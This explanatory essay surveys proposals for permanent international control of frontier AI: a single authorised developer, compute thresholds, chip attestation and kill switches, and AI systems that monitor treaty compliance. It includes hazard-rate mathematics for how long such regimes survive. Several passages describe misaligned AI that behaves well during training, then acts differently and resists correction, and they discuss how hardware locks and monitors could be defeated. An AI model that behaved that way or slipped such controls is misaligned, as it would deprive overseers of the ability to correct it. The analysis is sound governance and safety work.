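# Permanent international control of advanced AI: a single developer, hardware enforcement and AI-monitored compliance

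## What would it take to end the risk instead of postponing it?

Permanent international control of advanced AI is the idea that states should jointly and permanently stop anyone from building AI systems that could escape human control. An ordinary treaty to hold back a dangerous technology can work for decades and then collapse, and if the technology is dangerous enough, a single collapse may lead to disaster. Three proposals are meant to prevent this. One would give a single international body the sole right to build the most capable AI, another would build the rules into computer chips, and a third would use AI systems to watch for violations.

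### What states would be controlling

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers find good values for the weights by training the model. They repeatedly run it on huge quantities of text and other data, measure its errors, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Training takes compute, which means both the specialised chips and the calculations they perform, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, but the finished weights fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them can run the model on far fewer chips.

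Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because those systems change as the field advances, a law forbidding frontier AI needs someone to set a threshold and decide whether it should change too. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen without anyone giving it a bad goal, because training rewards behaviour, and a system may behave well during training for reasons that lead it to behave quite differently afterwards. All three proposals are motivated by the fear that a misaligned system much more capable than people could resist correction, and that people would not get a second chance.

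### Why one careful developer is not enough

If one company learns to build a dangerously capable system but stops because of the danger, other developers can usually catch up within a few years, as researchers change jobs, methods leak and chips improve. Some of them will also be careful, but the outcome depends on the least careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that, for risky technologies in general, caution by the first actor helps little if many incautious ones gain access soon after.

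States could respond with a restraint regime, meaning the rules, institutions and enforcement they use to limit a dangerous technology. The regime faces new developers and training runs every year. It fails if a single reckless developer gets through, and even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over enough years.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems and on how societies govern them, and that good practice at one company leads others to follow. He is right that the yearly risk isn't fixed in advance. But a restraint regime is one of the choices that could lower it, and Amodei grants that commercial competition also pushes it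 up. He also grants that the risks can become very small but never reach zero. That may be good enough for a few decades, but over centuries it matters whether the risk keeps shrinking.

### Delay, holding out and permanent prevention

People who want to restrain AI want different things from restraint, and a regime that satisfies some of them would fail others badly.

The most modest aim is delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A delay can do some good however it ends. If states slow development for five years before their agreement collapses, safety researchers will still have had those five years to work.

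A more ambitious aim is to hold dangerous AI back until somebody can build it safely. The regime then has to last only until researchers learn how to make very capable systems reliably do what their developers intend. If that takes twenty years, the agreement can collapse in year twenty-five without defeating its purpose, but not in year fifteen. This requirement is finite, but nobody knows how long the research will take, which makes planning hard.

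The most demanding aim is to prevent unsafe development permanently. Under that aim, a regime that ends in year 250 has failed just as much as one that ends in year five. The regime must never fail or, on a less strict reading, its total chance of failing over the whole future must stay small.

Whether control needs to be permanent depends on what happens after researchers learn to build AI safely. A safe method protects the world if everybody uses it, or if those who use it can defend everybody else against those who don't. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. If that defence is strong enough, the danger passes and the regime can wind down. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities like this, which open with one invention and close when protection becomes affordable. He also describes vulnerabilities for which no protective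 technology is possible, and which last as long as the world keeps the dangerous knowledge. The case for permanent control rests on the fear that misaligned AI belongs in this second category. Nobody has shown that it does, or that defence will be strong enough, and a government that dismantled its controls on the assumption that it would be might not be able to rebuild them in time.

A permanent regime cannot rely on every future government choosing to renew it, so its designers look for a self-entrenching arrangement, one whose operation makes its later collapse or removal less likely. If they succeeded, the result would be lock-in, a state of affairs, good or bad, that is extremely hard to change. Any mistakes in the design would then be extremely hard to correct.

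### The three proposals and how they fit together

An exclusive developer is an international body that alone may build AI above an agreed limit. Member states would ban all other projects above the limit, public or private, and the body would do the research on their behalf. A natural limit is a compute threshold, which caps the number of FLOP that anyone else may use to train a model, because regulators can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Much of the appeal is that this would end the race, since a developer with no rivals can stop for a year after a bad test result without being overtaken.

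Hardware enforcement builds the rules into the chips. A chip can produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed report about its identity and the software it runs, and an inspector can check the signature without trusting the owner. A stricter design would stop working without a current licence, or would not link up with thousands of other chips for an unapproved training run. Officials enforcing a written ban have to notice a breach and then agree to punish it. A chip that cannot perform the forbidden calculation makes both steps unnecessary, unless someone finds a way around the restriction.

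AI-enforced compliance means using AI systems to detect breaches of an agreement and, in stronger versions, to act against them. Such a system might compare chip sales with the chips that inspectors can locate, or search satellite images and electricity records for undeclared data centres. In the stronger versions, it could also revoke a suspect's chip licences without waiting for a committee to decide. This would avoid the political hesitation that lets violations go unpunished, but officials would lose the chance to catch a false alarm before the licences were revoked.

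The proposals cover different weaknesses, and a designer could combine them. Suppose a government decided, forty years into the agreement, to train a forbidden model in secret. Because only one developer is allowed to build advanced AI, the project would be illegal from the first day, and the government could not pass it off as ordinary research. The chips in its existing computers would be locked, so it would have to defeat the locks or manufacture its own chips. Meanwhile, AI monitors would be looking for the factory, the purchases and the power supply.

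The parts would also depend on one another. Hardware locks can separate permitted training from forbidden training only if some authority issues the permits. The AI monitors would have to find what locked chips cannot report, especially unlocked chips. These monitors might have to be frontier AI, which only the exclusive developer could build under the ban. In that case, the developer, which most needs monitoring, would supply the systems that monitor it.

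### Where the idea comes from

The idea that one authority could end a whole class of dangers predates the current debate about AI. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The concept is broader than world government. It includes a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, but also a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone finds worth following because everyone else enforces it. All of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom also thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging.

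An exclusive developer enforced through chips and AI monitors would be narrower than a singleton, since states could still run their own taxes, armies and schools. But within its own field it would need the power that defines a singleton, because a rival able to build frontier AI could undo the arrangement. The main objection to a singleton would also apply. Bostrom observes that when a single state goes wrong, other states can outcompete it, take in its emigrants, invade it, or show by example that there is a better way. None of these corrections is available with a singleton. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it for that reason.

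Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people could not un-invent it. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. It was luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

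The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features: states cannot reliably intercept small groups within their borders, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. A general remedy therefore needs both very effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In Bostrom's sketch of this policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around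 their neck, and AI software reads the feeds and passes suspicious ones to human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP.

Frontier AI currently looks more like the real atomic bomb than one that could be built at a kitchen table, because training it takes scarce, bulky hardware. As long as that hardware stays scarce, supporters of hardware enforcement can hope to monitor chips and data centres instead of everyone's home.

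Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks confidently denying it would be unreasonable. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology could end political progress. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and stressed the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

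In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential "is low and stays low". Michael Aird's forum post *what is existential security* collects the key passages. Ord distinguishes preserving humanity's potential, which he compares to fighting the latest fire, from protecting it, which means changing norms and institutions so that fire never again poses a serious threat. He does not ask for zero risk. At a steady 1 percent risk per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, but if the risk started there and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would exceed 90 percent. Ord thinks such a decline may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because a good institution built once lowers the risk in many later centuries.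 Advocates of permanent AI control hope for a similar lasting benefit from one particular institution.

### The politics in late 2026

In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in October, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), which cites the poll, argues that a slowdown by one country alone does not work and surveys ways for the United States and China to check on each other. Some politicians and campaigners want a ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei wants a slower pace but considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.

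Governments have so far taken much milder steps. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three bills in early December, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. All three are national bills, and approval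 before release comes late if the danger begins inside the laboratory.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The dialogue is to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, and the two governments also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the two agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this on his return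 and added that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

To have an exclusive developer, both countries would have to give up that contest and close their own frontier projects. Neither has signed anything that requires it to close even one, and no international regime restricts who may build frontier AI.

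## When does a small yearly chance of collapse become near-certain collapse?

Nobody can yet measure how often such a regime would fail, so all the yearly rates in this section are illustrative. They show how different patterns of risk affect the chance of collapse over time and are not estimates for any real proposal.

### The survival formula

The hazard rate is the chance that a regime fails in a given year, if it has survived until then. Write h₁ for the hazard in the first year, h₂ for the second, and hₜ for year t in general. To last n years the regime has to get through every one of them, and its chance of doing so is

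S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Each bracket is the probability that the regime survives one year, and S(n) is the probability that it survives to the end of year n.

With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance that the regime survives 100 years, S(100), is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. After 500 years it is below 1 percent. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival takes 1,000 years to fall to about 37 percent. Cutting a constant hazard to a tenth makes the regime last about ten times as long on average, but it still fails eventually.

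The cryptographer Martin Hellman made this argument about nuclear deterrence in his Cold War essay *Nuclear War*. He imagined someone playing Russian roulette once a day with a 600-chambered revolver. The player has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month and might live for several years, but adding chambers only delays the player's death. For the same reason, Hellman thought that halving the nuclear arsenals would not be enough. He later estimated that deterrence has around a 1 percent chance of failing each year. If that chance stayed constant, the world would have the same 37 percent chance of getting through a century.

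Halving a risk every year limits the total risk over all time, while halving it only once does not. A 1 percent risk that halves every year adds up to about 2 percent over all time, even though the risk in any one year never reaches zero. Supporters of nuclear abolition often point out that it never reaches zero, according to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). The article also quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. He found that if the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and each year's risk is 80 percent of the last, the total for all time is 5 percent.

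### What lasting forever requires

As long as failure is not certain in any single year, the regime has a positive chance of lasting forever if and only if its yearly hazards have a finite sum.

The first part of the proof uses the fact that 1 − h is never greater than e^(−h). The chance of surviving n years is therefore at most e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards so far, and this bound shrinks to zero if H grows without limit. The second part covers the case where the sum is finite. If it is, the hazards after some year add up to less than 1/2. The chance of failing after that year cannot exceed their sum, so a regime that gets that far has at least an even chance of lasting forever. Only finitely many years come before that point, and the regime has some chance of getting through each of them, so its overall chance of lasting forever is above zero.

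In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the continuous-time version of this condition to the survival of civilization as a whole. They write that catastrophe is avoidable only if the world is "on track eventually to grow ever safer".

Suppose a regime's yearly chance of collapse starts at 2 percent and falls by a tenth each year. These yearly chances add up to 0.2, which gives the regime about an 82 percent chance of lasting forever. Most of the danger comes early, and by year 50 the yearly chance of collapse is about 0.01 percent. If a source of risk that nobody manages to remove adds a constant 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance, the difference is hard to notice for the first few decades. The chance of surviving 100 years falls from 82 to 74 percent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years falls to about 30 percent, and the chance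 of lasting forever is zero.

A hazard can fall towards zero and still make failure certain. The standard case is a hazard proportional to 1/t, where t is the regime's age. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed one half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on for each block twice as long as the last. Suppose the hazard is 1/50 in the first year, 1/51 in the second, 1/52 in the third, and so on. Most of the factors in the survival formula cancel, leaving a 49/(49 + n) chance of surviving n years. Each halving of that chance takes twice as long as the one before, so the regime has an even chance of lasting 49 years, a one in four chance of lasting 147 and a one in eight chance of lasting 343.

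If a regime's yearly chance of collapse is 2 percent divided by its age in years, it has an 86 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 75 percent chance of surviving a million. With a numerator larger than 2 percent, it would probably collapse sooner.

| Yearly hazard | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
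| 2%, falling by a tenth each year | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| The same, plus a constant 0.1% | 74% | 30% | 0 |
| 1/50, then 1/51, then 1/52 … | 33% | 5% | 0 |
| 2% divided by the regime's age in years | 90% | 86% | 0 |

A regime with a zero in the last column can still last a long time. The one in the bottom row is certain to fail eventually, but for almost 13,000 years its odds of survival are better than those of the regime with an 82 percent chance of lasting forever. Over the next few thousand years, the size of the hazards matters as well as whether their sum is finite. Even a hazard that never falls below a certain level, or floor, can be acceptable for a limited period if that floor is low enough. To keep the total chance of failure under 10 percent for 10,000 years, a constant hazard would have to be below about 1 in 95,000 a year.

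### A test for the three proposals

The long-run chance of collapse under each of the three proposals depends on whether the proposal lowers the yearly hazard once, keeps lowering it, or leaves a floor. Much of their appeal comes from a single reduction. A ban on rival developers removes most competing projects around the time it takes effect. Hardware locks may keep reducing the hazard for some years, but only until the older unlocked chips have worn out. Combining safeguards also lowers the hazard only once. If a violator makes one attempt a year and has to beat three independent safeguards, each of which stops nine attempts in ten, the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year.

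AI monitors are a more natural candidate for continuing reduction, since each generation could be better than the last, but they would have to keep improving fast enough. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, analysed a risk that falls by some proportion every year. If the proportion stays the same, the eventual probability of war is below one. If the proportion shrinks at a constant rate, war becomes certain in the long run. Suppose a 2 percent hazard falls by 10 percent after the first year, then by 9 percent, then by 8.1 percent, and so on. It levels off at about 0.7 percent. In year five this regime's hazard is 1.4 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for a regime whose hazard keeps falling by 10 percent a year, and no government could tell from their records which was which.

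Advancing technology may also add to the danger while safeguards improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/t², while technology multiplies it by t raised to some power k. If k is 0.5, the hazards have a finite sum and survival is possible. If k is 1.5, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, even though the safety measures are the same and the hazard still falls every year. A restraint regime with steadily improving inspectors could likewise collapse eventually if dangerous training gets cheaper fast enough.

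Freezing technology would stop that growth, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that complete stagnation leaves the hazard unchanged. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than today's, but if the past century were replayed enough times, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually. This counts against the idea that a successful freeze is safe merely because nothing is changing. It has less force against a ban on frontier AI alone, because inspection methods and other protective technologies could keep improving. Whether anything, such as a shared flaw in all its safeguards, would permanently keep the hazard of an AI regime from falling below some level is a separate and harder question.

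### If the regime only has to last until AI is safe

The infinite sum matters much less to those who want restraint only until researchers can build very capable AI safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a substantial pause of this kind. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

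Under this aim, a regime succeeds if safe methods arrive before it fails. Suppose that each year there is a 3 percent chance that safe methods arrive and a 1 percent chance that the regime fails. In the other 96 percent of cases, the regime continues into the next year with the same chances. Safe methods are three times as likely as failure to come first, so the regime has a 75 percent chance of success. In general, if safe methods arrive at rate s and the regime fails at rate f, the chance of success is s/(s + f).

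So a constant 1 percent yearly risk of collapse, which would almost certainly end a permanent regime eventually, still leaves a temporary one with fairly good odds. Those odds depend only on the ratio between the rate at which safe methods arrive and the rate of failure. If both rates were ten times lower, the chance of success would still be 75 percent, though the average wait would grow from 25 years to 250. Doubling the rate at which safe methods arrive or halving the rate of failure would raise the chance of success to 86 percent. A regime that slowed safety research could therefore lose as much as it gained from better enforcement.

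Now suppose the regime itself has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the catastrophe, for instance through an accident at its own laboratory. The chance that safety comes first falls to 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60 percent. This added risk can cancel out the benefit of stronger control. A weak regime with a 1 percent yearly chance of collapse and no chance of causing a catastrophe itself would succeed 75 percent of the time. A powerful regime with only a 0.25 percent yearly chance of collapse but a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would succeed about 71 percent of the time.

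The 3 percent is the least certain number here. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. There may also be no safe method. If the chance that one exists is 70 percent, the 75 percent falls to about 53, because in the remaining cases the regime waits for a method that doesn't exist, and a constant yearly chance of collapse eventually ends it. A government that intends the regime to be temporary may find, after decades without a solution, that it needs a permanent one.

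AI might also become safe gradually rather than in a single year. In a model by Binder that Bostrom summarises, the danger of launching advanced AI declines while background risks accumulate. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, because after that, waiting another year adds more danger than it removes.

### How much depends on the assumptions

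The yearly chance of collapse may well rise over time. The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rival powers during which computing capacity keeps growing. The more compute each side has, the faster it could reach the frozen frontier by cheating, and the less time the other side has to respond. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the catch-up time shrinks, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. By comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China, includes a pause of five years.

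Gan's inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not measurements, so the exact number of months means little. The direction matters more, because a rising hazard greatly reduces the chance of lasting. If a 1 percent yearly hazard grows by a twentieth each year, the chance of lasting 50 years is about 12 percent, compared with 61 percent if the hazard stays constant.

Another common objection is that the years are not independent. The Strategist's article argues that coin flips are a poor model of nuclear risk because events in one year change the odds in the next. The probability of war was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides in 1962. The article also cites the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty".

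This is a good objection to assuming a fixed rate, but the survival formula still holds. Each hₜ is already the chance of failure given that the regime has lasted so far, so it can reflect whatever governments learned from earlier crises. They would still have to keep learning fast enough to keep the sum of the hazards finite. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year would have given the world about an even chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1960 to 2026, so Snow's failed forecast does not show that the long-run danger was imaginary.

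A long record of success can also be deceptive. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that when people don't know a constant hazard rate, their best estimate of it falls as time passes without failure, even if the object has become no sturdier. Suppose a new regime is equally likely to have a constant hazard of 2 percent or 0.1 percent a year. The best estimate for its first year is 1.05 percent. If it survives a century, the lower rate becomes much more likely and the estimate drops to about 0.34 percent. An observer might conclude that the institutions had matured, even though the hazard had stayed the same throughout. Ord adds that if the true rate is certain to exceed some positive minimum, the improvement in the estimate fades and the probability of survival eventually declines exponentially again.

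The assumption that most exaggerates the danger is that every collapse is an irrecoverable catastrophe. States might restore a failed regime before anyone builds a dangerous system, and Plan A tries to make this easier. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, the computing capacity built since it began would be destroyed, either through kill switches that the rival controls or because the data centres are in third countries, where they can be destroyed without starting a world war.

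Suppose that a regime has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, but states restore it in time in nine cases out of ten. The chance of an unrepaired collapse is then 0.1 percent a year. For the temporary aim, this raises the chance that safety is achieved before such a collapse from 75 percent to about 97 percent, a larger gain than any plausible improvement in the locks or the inspectors would achieve. For the permanent aim, the regime can be expected to last longer, but its chance of lasting forever is still zero unless collapses keep becoming rarer or repairs keep becoming more reliable.

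## How would a single international AI developer work?

Whether a ban on rival developers could last depends partly on what its members would have to agree to, and the published proposals differ widely on this. They all concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do, and the superintelligence that might follow it. Most would delay AGI, but the most detailed plan for a joint developer would probably bring it forward.

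### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one institution do all the world's advanced AI research, while member states outlaw training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else. Members would start with cloud-computing companies, which already record the size of the jobs they run for customers and could refuse any above the limit. Because governments and rich companies can also buy their own chips, members would then track chips. They would also stop exporting chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would continue as before.

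The laboratory would work slowly on purpose. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and look for designs whose behaviour they could understand and limit. They would move on to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and have no internet connection. Staff would accept monitoring of their private lives and could not take similar jobs after leaving.

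Any country could join, though not every member would take part in the most sensitive research. The first benefits would be scientific results, perhaps new medicines, since the laboratory could share a discovery with one more country at almost no cost. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a technique for making a small model do the work of a large one may be a safety advance, but applying it to the largest existing models would produce something more dangerous. The laboratory would therefore have to vet its findings before showing them even to members, who would have to trust its account of whatever it held back. They say much less about politics, proposing no voting rule and setting aside the question of whether states would ever agree to the ban.

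*Taking control* (2023) pairs the same laboratory with a global compute cap, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents a draft treaty for such a cap. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, begins with countries passing laws strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies, including a joint laboratory called GUARD, then keep the ban from collapsing under rivalry between states. Researchers work towards transformative AI under human control only after that. The plan comes closest to promising permanence, since its second phase is supposed to produce an oversight system "that does not collapse over time".

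The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests drawing the boundary by risk instead of by compute. Very high-risk systems would be legal only inside an international joint laboratory, and systems that threaten humanity would be illegal even there until sufficient safeguards exist. Without such a limit on its own work, an exclusive developer could become the main source of the danger.

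### A venture led by the United States

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, proposes a very different design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would be a commercial venture in which countries and companies buy shares, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Forethought's earlier *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes.

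The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares, but companies would have no votes. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

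Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the consortium's. The project, which would eventually build superintelligence, would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development because it would put the project far enough ahead to pause at the dangerous moments.

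The founders would also need protection from the United States, which might seize the data centres once AGI existed. Half the computing capacity would therefore be in other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights. Non-members that refrain from large training runs would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the rules would lose all trade connected with AI.

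The draft treaty sets up an interim arrangement, to be replaced no later than 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. Forethought presents the scheme tentatively and has no current plans to develop it further.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal that builds on the consortium idea, would give more parties the power to stop dangerous work. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing capacity in a few secure sites and coordinate development there. The organisation could cut off access to its computers. Member states would have collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, could intervene alone. The members' powers would be a check on the organisation if it abused its position, but would also give them more ways to make the arrangement collapse.

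### Two designs that are easy to confuse with it

People often call an exclusive developer a "CERN for AI", but the best-developed plan under that name gives nobody exclusive rights. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European research centre for trustworthy general-purpose AI, costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its first members would be EU states, associated states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The members would keep ultimate control, and two independent expert boards would check that the research served the centre's mission and that plans to scale up or release models were sound. The centre could license its technology and rent out computing capacity.

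A European AI centre modelled on CERN is meant to make Europe competitive. Irgens and Hoos, who complain that the European Commission attaches the CERN label to much weaker schemes, also want such a centre to restore Europe's "technological sovereignty". No other laboratory would have to close, so a successful centre would add another competitor. People may confuse this with a single international developer because only CERN has a Large Hadron Collider. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as a precedent for control through concentrated equipment, but CERN's monopoly rests on the cost of the machine, and no treaty forbids a rival from building another. Several companies can already afford to train frontier AI, so cost would not give an AI centre the same monopoly.

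The other design is a ban with no authorised developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. The draft forbids all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of any existing model above 10²³ FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could legally repeat work that a company had finished by early 2025.

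Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full rated speed, they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a forbidden training run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. They could pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, though, so small violations would be easy to hide. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites.

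An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A technical body would track chips and monitor training, and its director could tighten the limits for up to 30 days without waiting for the council.

Enforcement starts with a complaint. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If doubts remain, the council can order a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. It can order up to 20 of these inspections a year in any one country. After finding a violation, the council can impose extra monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. A state with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions without waiting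 for the council, but it should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must publish its reasons and stop when the threat is gone, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

The consensus rule is the weak point. The council's only initial members are the two countries best placed to cheat, and under the current draft, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. If one did, the other would have to rely on the threat of force and on its own intelligence services, whose work the draft explicitly protects.

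A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The treaty has no expiry date, but the ban is supposed to end once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and other safeguards are in place. One suggested condition for lifting the ban is a globally monitored development project, so a successful ban could lead to something close to an exclusive developer.

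| | MAGIC | Forethought's project | MIRI's draft ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any country | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | Any country, starting with the US and China |
| Who may exceed the limit | The consortium | The project, and members with its approval | Nobody, apart from approved specialised runs |
| Limit | 10²⁴ FLOP, lower over time | 10²⁷ FLOP, adjustable | 10²⁴ FLOP, adjustable |
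| Who decides | No voting rule | Shareholding countries, with 52% for the US | US and China by consensus |
| Who holds the weights | The secure facility | Founders, each with an encrypted part | Whoever trained the model |
| Benefits | Discoveries first, economic gains later | Profits, model access and chips | Safe AI uses and supervised computing |
| Violators | Lose access to chips and chip-making equipment | Lose all AI-related trade | Face sanctions, then sabotage or force |

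### Why a leading country might sign

The United States has reason to seek an agreement because it can achieve little alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries therefore need each other's cooperation, and that of almost everyone else who has large numbers of chips.

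The country leading in AI would give up an advantage it already has, while a country in second place would give up the hope of winning. The draft agreement concedes that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. American officials currently describe the lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, which makes it especially hard to give up.

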